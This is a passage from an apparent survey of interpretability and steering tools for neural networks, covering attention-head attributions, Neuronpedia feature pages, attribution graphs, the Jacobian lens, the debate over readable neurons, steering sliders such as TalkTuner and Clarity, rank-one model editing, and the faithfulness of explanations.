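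If one feature has a strength of 2 at the query token, another has a strength of 3 at the key token, and the head matches them with a weight of 0.5, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. A second table gives the equivalent breakdown for what the head copies. The features come from a method related to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with a dictionary of 10 million features.

The simplest of the four heads that Luger and colleagues describe is a variant of an *induction head*, a type of head that continues repeated text. Lin and Chanin show an ordinary induction head in a small Qwen model. When a text repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each piece of the name to whatever followed that piece last time. The variant, in Claude, matched rhymes instead. From "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, it attended to the line break after "dream".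 The attributions paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied the line break itself, as in ordinary induction, so only the matching was loose.

Earlier research had found that the next attention head helps measure the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, since the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The principal component views showed three distinct clusters. The attributions suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tried different years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

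A third head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained one. Its principal component views showed one continuous cloud. The attributions suggested that the head more generally finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it, which also fitted examples of sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour but are not sure, because they checked only a handful of examples and cannot state the rule precisely enough to test it.

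The last head mostly attended between names of places, people and teams, in no obvious pattern. The researchers found a clue when they typed in a sentence and the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

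The head's weights explain this behaviour. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head converts them to queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero, so the head suppresses attention to the country's own cities.

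The head's behaviour was less tidy on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. The attributions showed a Zambia feature active at the "a", where an earlier head had put it after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. A display of only tokens and attention weights could not have revealed this. Many other examples still did not fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues say that they understand only part of what the head does.

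They conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of text. The name "multiple-choice head", for example, may be misleading if the head was found using only multiple-choice questions. The four cases are persuasive on this point because they include failures and partial answers. But the tool's makers chose and investigated the heads themselves, so the cases provide little evidence of how outsiders would fare.

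Another limitation of the attributions is that they explain one pair of tokens at a time, while softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 6 and token B a score of 4. If both are present, A gets 88% of the weight and B gets 12%. If A is absent, B gets all of it. B's score and its attributions are the same in both cases, so they cannot show that the head follows the rule "attend to A if possible, otherwise B".

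The open-source release includes the interface but not two functions that helped to explain the last head: typing in a sentence, and ranking all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens. The release has still made the method widely available, and by June 2026 Lin and Chanin had added pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models to Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research.

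### Feature pages and maps

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform for exploring and steering the internals of AI models. Each feature has its own page, with a short machine-written label at the top. The page then shows the words whose probability the feature raises or lowers most, a histogram of its activations, and the passages that activated it most strongly, with the relevant tokens coloured. Users can check the label by typing in their own text to see whether the feature responds. For example, a feature called "French legal text" should respond to a new French contract but not to a French recipe.

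These pages need adapting to the model. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe pages for an experimental OpenAI model trained only on Python code. One of its neurons activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". Showing only positive activations would miss the second pattern, so the new pages show both. The usual labelling software also produced descriptions like "snippets of code", which applies to all of the model's input. A version written for Python gave more useful ones, such as "for loop and its iterable".

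Users can't read all 131,000 pages, so other tools help them find the relevant ones. ConceptViz, for instance, starts from a concept the user enters. Concept Explorer (March 2026) and SAEfarer (September 2026) are newer tools for exploring large collections of features.

A map of features usually places two of them close together if their decoder directions or labels are similar. Flattening thousands of dimensions onto a screen distorts some distances, but even a perfect map of directions could mislead. In the HeadVis cases, the features that the multiple-choice head treats as nearly interchangeable are almost at right angles in the residual stream, so a map of directions would place them far apart. It would place countries fairly close to their own cities, although another head treats them as opposites. Such a map is good for finding related features, but it cannot show which ones the network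 uses in the same way.

### Attribution graphs

A feature page shows what activates a feature across many texts. An attribution graph shows how features in different layers combine to produce one particular output. The open-source program circuit-tracer builds these graphs, and users can explore them on Neuronpedia. A standard example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model should complete with "Austin". The program works as follows:

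1. It replaces each MLP layer with a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. Anything the transcoder fails to predict goes into the graph as an "error node".
2. It runs the prompt and freezes the attention weights at the values they take.
3. With the attention frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. A contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection.
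4. It removes the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from a feature for capital cities, and 0.3 from an error node. The Texas feature contributes nearly half of the 2.5 total, and the error node's 12% is unexplained.

The remaining graph can still be large, so users group related features. For example, several features that respond to Texas might become a single "Texas" node. The grouping is a hypothesis, which the user can test by changing the features' activations. Switching off the Texas group should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with California features should make the model answer "Sacramento". If the answer does not change, the graph has probably left out another route to the answer, or the group contains the wrong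 features.

Freezing the attention simplifies the calculation but leaves out an important part of the explanation. The graph can show that information about Texas came from the token "Dallas", but not why a head attended to that token. The graph also covers only one prompt, and a large error node may hide a step that matters.

The research group OpenMOSS has addressed the gap in attention by adding units called Lorsa features, short for low-rank sparse attention, to its graphs, which Lin and colleagues made available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show these units as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that caused that unit to attend from one token to another, much as HeadVis does for whole heads. But each Lorsa feature can write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues note that this splits a behaviour like induction,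 which can copy any token, into many separate features. The user may then see a long list of features when one general rule would describe the behaviour better.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic released in July 2026, lists the words that a model's activations point towards at a chosen layer. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one, then converts the result into words as the model's final step would. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any steps, and the lens on Neuronpedia lists "spiders" first. The site offered lenses for 36 models in July, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced an improved version in October. However, an attempt to reproduce the lens's advantage failed on two old, small models,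 GPT-2 small and medium. The older logit lens, which doesn't use the matrix, was better at recovering the model's own next word at 33 of the 34 layers tested. It was also better at anticipating words further ahead, which the Jacobian lens is meant to be good at. The test fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result may therefore not apply to larger models, but it is a good reason to compare the two lenses on a model before relying on either.

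### The dispute over neurons

SAEs and transcoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread such evidence and can study neurons directly.

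Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer interpretable. Superposition, which makes neurons combine unrelated things, should be worst in small networks because they have fewer neurons. But across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

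According to Cammarata, neurons in language models often look polysemantic because they grow by association during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and another 7% or so had two related jobs. The neuron for "for" and "sorted" would count as two readable poles. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how broadly one defines a job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise, and it is not directly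 comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a different model and test.

The essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought that it did not significantly change the overall picture and that it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still unclear. This is the central problem, since someone can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer.

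*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or "experts". When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used those descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time.

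That test was fairly easy because it compared passages that activate a neuron with random text. A description of just "Colorado" would usually pass, even if the neuron responds to only some mentions of Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible repair of this kind could. The descriptions therefore contain information about what the neurons do, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

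In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai extended the first experiment to 23 models, measuring how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire's figure left out an expert that is always switched on, and including it raised the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%.

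These results show that a complete account of one prediction would be far too long for a screen, even if single neurons are readable. Reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take 79 hours at one per second. By contrast, an SAE that Lin and Chanin list for Qwen 3 8B has about 80 active features per token in the layer it covers. The comparison is rough because the SAE figure covers one layer and the neuron figure covers a whole model, but extracted features do have the advantage of giving a shorter account.

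However, an SAE does not reproduce the activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that SAEs could still be useful and that nobody knew how to measure their quality. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts. Bushnaq's objection applies to neurons too, because loss falls so slowly as computing power grows that a 2.9% rise may also represent a considerable drop in ability.

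Some of the disagreement comes from looking only at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

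They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so the result is only as reliable as the lens. It still suggests an easy improvement to neuron pages. The existing machine-written description of this neuron covers only when it activates and does not mention John. That description comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described every neuron in the model and used the results in an interface.

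Newer evidence also suggests that many neurons have more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system that separates a neuron's meanings and describes each one. On three language models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than descriptions produced in a single pass. This counts against giving each neuron only one label, but it also shows that a page could present a polysemantic neuron as a short list of meanings, without the need to train an SAE.

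Goodfire once offered an SAE interface for exploring Llama 3 but had withdrawn it by February 2026, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The evidence so far supports a return to neurons for some purposes, since they need no second network and are more readable than the 2023 results suggested, but it does not show that neurons are enough for tracing a whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report practical tests in which neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The 90% figure has not yet been independently tested, though inneratom-ai plans to do this next.

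## Steering and editing neural networks through an interface

Several tools let users change a readable feature inside a network with a slider, but users can easily misunderstand what the slider does. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they used one in SemanticLens, a web tool for examining image-recognition models. The slider rescaled a feature's activation while the model processed an image, and did not change the stored weights. Four participants thought it adjusted the weights, a fifth thought it fine-tuned the model, and only one understood how it worked.

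### Three uses of one control

The confusion matters because researchers can use the same change as a *test intervention* (probing an internal state, then discarding the output), as steering or as a lasting edit, and these uses differ in how much has to go right.

| | Test intervention | Steering | Lasting edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it achieve the change? | A failure is informative too | It has to work on every input while it is on | It has to work until someone reverses it |
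| Does it spare other behaviour? | Not essential, as nobody uses the output | Essential while it is on | Essential for every later user |
| Does it carry over to new cases? | Matters only for general claims | It has to cover new questions | It has to cover rewordings and consequences too |
| How does it end? | With the test | The user switches it off | Someone restores the old parameters |

All eight SemanticLens participants corrected two model errors. In the first, words written across a picture misled the model. In the second, the model predicted a lower-status job when a man was replaced with a woman. One participant fixed the first error without recognising what was wrong.

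The change was therefore easy to make, but these were single images with obvious faults. Three participants pointed out that correcting one image does not show that the fix works on others. Three worried that changing one component might disturb the rest, and one of them asked for a score for the effect on the whole model.

### What a strength slider does

Most steering tools for language models use some version of this equation:

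h′ = h + *a* × d

The state *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *d* is the feature's direction, and *a* is the strength the user sets. Suppose a model is answering a question about lions and its state is (3, 1), where the first number represents lions and the second represents sea life. The sea-life feature has direction (0, 1). Later layers rescale the state to a standard length before using it, so the last column of the table shows the proportions they receive.

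| Strength | New state | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | (3, −3) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| −1 | (3, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0 | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 12 | (3, 13) | (0.22, 0.97) |

At a strength of 2, sea life counts as much as lions in the model's state. At 12, sea life so outweighs the question that the model may write about fish whatever the user asked. A strength of −1 removes sea life from the state, while −4 pushes the state in the opposite direction, which may represent something the label does not mention. Directions in real models also overlap, so steering one concept can change another. If the steering direction d were (0.6, 0.8), for example, a strength of 2 would also raise the lion number by 1.2.

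Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that increasing the steering strength made the model worse at following instructions, for every method whose strength they varied. In a mild example from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a model with an alcohol feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then added a warning to drink responsibly. In a severe example, the model had a China feature turned up and answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

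The same slider setting can have very different effects in different models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average state length of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model. A steering strength of 10 was the top of their range for Llama but would have little effect in Qwen. A slider that showed strength as a share of the state's length would be easier to interpret.

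The SemanticLens slider multiplies a feature's activation by a number between 0 and 2, so it can remove or double a feature but cannot activate an inactive one. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp a feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value. They then add back whatever the sparse autoencoder (SAE) failed to reconstruct, so that its errors do not damage the output.

Neuronpedia's steering demos let users try their own conversations on a steered model and share the results. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a demo, made with Anthropic, that compares an ordinary Llama 70B with a version whose activations are capped. They report that the capped model gives fewer harmful and sycophantic replies, and invite users to try to break it. Comparing the two versions shows whether steering changed a particular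 conversation, but a user would have to run many unrelated prompts to learn what else it changed.

### When the label does not match the effect

A feature's label is usually based on the texts that activate the feature most. A user can learn from it when the feature is active, but not what will happen when someone steers the feature by turning it up or down. Developers often check a label by steering the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a grid of settings, varying the strength and whether they steered single features, groups of features or random directions.

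The clearest case is a Gemma feature whose label describes disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we". Steering at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers to 61.1%, as the label would suggest, but every answer then used the collective "we". The text was as fluent and varied as before. A user who turned this feature down to remove disclaimers would also change the model's voice, an effect not described anywhere on the page.

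A similar feature in Qwen did the opposite of what its label suggests. Amplifying it reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% of answers and replaced them with a contemplative, philosophical tone. However, most of the steered answers were partly incoherent. Only 12 of 96 passed a strict test for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for loops and very short outputs, found no problems.

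The team then screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features and found no other coherent switches of this kind. The screen could have missed some, because Qwen's text tends to break down at the strengths where a switch might appear. The study shows that labels can be misleading about effects, but not how often they are.

Combining features caused a different problem. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left unrelated tasks intact, but subtracting all three at once produced tomato soup recipes with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and instructions. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team used random directions that disturbed the model's internal state by a similar amount. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated tasks, while amplifying one at the same setting broke none. Sliders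 that are safe individually may be harmful together, so a tool has to test the combination a user has chosen.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) similarly found that even experts are much better at finding a feature that recognises a concept than one that produces it. Ten AI agents chose features for 20 concepts from a dictionary of about 131,000. At distinguishing texts about a concept from other texts, the best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts chose. At steering, the best agent's features scored 31.47 and the experts' scored 57.75.

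### AxBench and the reply

Steering also has to compete with simply asking the model. Wu and colleagues tested twelve methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The task was to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

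score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any grade is zero. The "Bonsoir" answer, with grades of 2, 2 and 1, scores 1.5. The guide to Beijing scores 0 because it does not follow the instruction.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written request to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
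| ReFT-r1 | Steers along a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Steers along the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Steers along the feature's direction | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers along a single direction, so its result suggests that the main problem is the choice of direction. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157.

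Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more modest than the claim in their full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". On the larger Gemma model, well-chosen features came close to AxBench's LoRA result for that model (about 0.6) but still trailed prompting. The method failed to steer a Llama model well.

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the features that were active in posts with that tag, dropped features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches per site. For each match, they generated answers at 20 strengths and chose the best strength.

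Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench applied one steering strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The choice of features and labels better explains the difference between the two sets of results. AxBench started from a list of machine-written labels, many of which describe particular words instead of broader ideas. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with those labels, their results largely agreed with AxBench's. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags, so part of the gain probably came from simpler concepts.

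The two findings are compatible because a typical feature with a machine-written label steers badly, while a carefully selected one can steer about as well as light fine-tuning. Someone who types a word into a tool's search box is more likely to get a feature that steers badly, unless the tool has tested its features for steering.

### TalkTuner

Prompting is a less convenient way to correct a chatbot's inferences about its user, because the user may not know it has made any. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which adds a dashboard next to the chat. The dashboard shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The user can pin an estimate at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The underlying model, LLaMa2Chat-13B,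 is now several generations old.

The estimates come from simple classifiers that the team trained on the model's activations during 13,900 invented conversations. Pinning an attribute adds a classifier's direction to the state in ten layers, with a strength of 8. The team trained separate sets of classifiers for reading and controlling the attributes.

To test the controls, they asked 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which user. It was correct in 93–100% of cases with the control set and 80–93% with the reading set. The reading set was slightly better at identifying the attributes, so, as with SAE features, the best direction for detecting an attribute was not the best for changing it.

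This test counts a stereotyped answer as a success without checking whether it is still correct. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status towards low, and got an eight-day itinerary. Three found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

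These discoveries are useful leads, but an answer pinned at "100% female" shows what the model does when someone forces its state in that direction. The model may respond differently to a woman in an ordinary conversation. To confirm a bias, researchers would need to compare the model's unsteered conversations with men to those with women.

Five participants volunteered that they preferred the buttons to writing a long prompt about themselves. This convenience is an advantage that AxBench did not measure. But sixteen of the nineteen participants were students or researchers, and the study was designed to collect reactions and design ideas, so it provides little evidence about how the general public would use such a dashboard.

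### Concept bottlenecks and Clarity

TalkTuner looks for concepts in a finished model, whereas a *concept bottleneck model* has them built in. It first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, with knee X-rays as one example.

In a made-up example, a model grades arthritis as 0.5 + 1.2 × bone spurs + 0.8 × joint narrowing. For one patient, it estimates 0.1 for bone spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 1.34. A doctor who can see a spur changes the 0.1 to 1, and the grade rises to 2.42. This is steering because it changes the grade for this patient but leaves the model unchanged for the next patient's X-ray.

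The correction has a predictable effect only if each concept value represents just the concept it is named after. During training, a model may learn to encode other information about the X-ray in small differences in the bone-spur value. Replacing that value with 1 then deletes this information, which can make the predicted grade less accurate. The method also requires somebody to choose the concepts and label enough examples of each.

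Guide Labs has applied the approach to language. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which the company calls the first inherently interpretable language model. According to Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026), all the model's predictions pass through a layer of concepts, and the score of each possible next word is a linear function of the concepts' activations. The effect of changing an activation on those scores is therefore easy to calculate, but its effect on a whole answer is harder to foresee, because each piece of text the model generates influences the others.

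Nguyen tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and another language model graded the results. The average score for including the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen did not test prompting or any other method for comparison, and used different concepts and a different grader from AxBench, so the figures do not show whether building in the concepts makes steering work better.

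In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chat interface for a version of this model that follows instructions. The interface lists the concepts behind each piece of an answer. A steering button opens a search box where the user picks concepts to amplify or suppress, and a panel compares the answers with and without steering. In the company's first example, an answer about African wildlife leaves out fish. The user searches for "marine", amplifies "Marine Sea Life" and gets an answer about fish.

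In the second example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. The example does not justify this, because neutral wording in one description is not evidence of how the model would rank applicants. A relevant test would use pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The concept's name does not mention gender, so a user has to guess that it is the right one to suppress. Guide Labs reports no user study of Clarity.

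### Rewriting an association

Lasting edits to neural networks also have a visual precedent. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, built an interface for changing a network that generates images. To put hats on horses, for instance, the user takes three steps:

1. *Copy:* select a rider's helmet in one generated image.
2. *Paste:* place it on a horse's head in another image.
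3. *Context:* mark the heads of horses in a few more images, to indicate where the new rule should apply.

About eight seconds later, the network also draws hats on horses in new images. The third step lets the user control how the edit carries over to new cases, a control that most steering interfaces do not offer.

The method treats one layer's weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values, so that v = Wk. The key k is a pattern of activations that represents what is at some place in the image, and the value v determines what the network draws there. The edit has to make a chosen key k\* produce a new value v\* while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

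W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C records which keys are common and how they overlap. The software chooses Λ, a list with one number per row of W, so that k\* produces v\*. This is called a *rank-one* change because every row of W changes by a multiple of the same list, C⁻¹k\*. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so the software finds Λ by trial and improvement but keeps the direction of the change fixed.

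Suppose a user wants treetops to grow from domes. The row of W that controls how much treetop the network draws starts as (0, 0), so nothing produces treetops. The table shows how much treetop each object produces after the edit, first if C weights all keys equally, and then if spires are far more common than anything else.

| Object | Key | All keys equally common: row is (1, 0) | Spires far more common: row is about (1, −0.75) |
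|---|---|---|---|
| Dome | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Spire | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wall | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 |

In the first case, spires grow some foliage because their key overlaps with the key for domes. In the second, the formula protects spires but does more damage to walls. The method therefore shifts damage towards rare inputs, where a user who looks through a few typical images is least likely to notice it.

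Bau and colleagues report that their method produced more realistic results than ordinary fine-tuning and was better at achieving the intended effect. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapts the method to image classifiers.

Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the formula to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the key is the pattern of activations in a middle layer at the end of the tower's name. The software searches for a value that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris", then changes the weights as before.

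### Side effects of lasting edits

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but changing one association does not guarantee this. An edit can also change too much, altering the model's output about other landmarks with similar keys.

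Editing has performed worse in later tests than in early ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to correct language models' wrong answers to ordinary questions. The edits worked 38.5% of the time, while earlier research had reported about 96%. One reason was that earlier tests gave the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake could not affect the words after it. Performance also collapsed after about 1,000 edits in a row.

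In their 2026 steering-grid work, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the same vector at every token. A developer could store that vector in the model as a constant, which would turn the steering into an edit with identical effects. Every user would then get the recipes full of codes, with no slider to undo the steering.

### Correcting a model's reasons

Instead of changing weights directly, a person can mark what is wrong with an explanation and have the model retrained. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) describe one way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The user marks inputs that should not matter, and training then minimises

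prediction error + λ × (sum of squared gradients for the marked inputs)

A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input, and λ sets how much the user's marks count.

A classifier's training photographs of horses might all carry a photographer's watermark. If its score is w₁ × horse shape + w₂ × watermark, any weights that add up to 1 fit the photographs equally well. When the user marks the watermark as irrelevant, the penalty is λ × w₂², which is smallest when w₂ = 0, so training moves all the weight to the shape without losing accuracy on these photographs. If some horses were hard to recognise without the watermark, accuracy on the training data would fall, as it does after a justified edit to the asthma curve.

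The marks apply again at every retraining, as training constraints on an additive model do. But retraining is slow and can change behaviour that nobody complained about. The network may also start relying on another shortcut, such as the colour of the photographs' borders, in place of the watermark, just as an additive model can shift to a correlated variable.

### Why visual editors are rarer than viewers

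A picture of a neural network's features, unlike the chart of an additive model, leaves out most of the calculation, so dragging something in the picture does not specify which weights to change. Bau and colleagues solved this for one kind of change by having the user show the desired result in images. Text has no equally obvious equivalent, because one example sentence does not show which rewordings and consequences the user wants the edit to cover.

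Checking an edit is also much slower than in GAM Changer, which recalculates accuracy after every drag of a curve. To test a single feature, Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers, 20 at each of 20 strengths, and these showed only whether steering achieved its aim on one kind of task. The SemanticLens participant wanted a score for global effects, which would require many more answers on unrelated tasks, too many to generate while a user waits.

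An editing tool needs access to the model's weights, which companies do not release for many of the most capable models. A viewing tool can instead display activations that someone else has recorded. Mistakes in editing also do more harm, because a bad edit affects everyone who uses the model, while a misleading display confuses one person. A version history like GAM Changer's would help to undo the edit, but it would not reverse decisions people had already made using the edited model.

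Demand for visual editing may also be low. In AxBench, prompting was the best method on average, and its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one. Most people who want a chatbot to behave differently can add a sentence to the prompt, see the result at once and delete the sentence if they don't like it. Visual editing is more likely to be worth the effort where a model can't be prompted, as with image classifiers, or where users could override the prompt.

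## Whether a visual explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Users can rarely check this, so they tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this second quality plausibility and warns against confusing it with faithfulness. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the explanation has legal consequences.

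The refused loan applicant from the first section lost 1.6 points for a short time in the job and 1 point for debts. A letter that gave debts as the main reason would be plausible, since lenders worry about debts, but unfaithful. A letter that mentioned only the job would be simpler, but would leave out 1 of the 2.6 points lost. An explanation can be faithful even if the model is wrong. If people who have just changed jobs repay as reliably as anyone else, the penalty is a mistake, and a faithful explanation will show it, as the asthma curve did in the pneumonia model.

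Plausibility may still be weak evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two across a small sample of language models, with larger models generally writing better explanations. Because the correlation is across models, it is little help in judging a single explanation from one model.

### A convincing map of a random network

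Suppose a saliency map outlines a tumour in a chest X-ray, and a radiologist finds it convincing. Replacing all the network's weights with random numbers would leave it unable to recognise anything. If the map still outlines the tumour afterwards, the outline does not depend on what the network learned.

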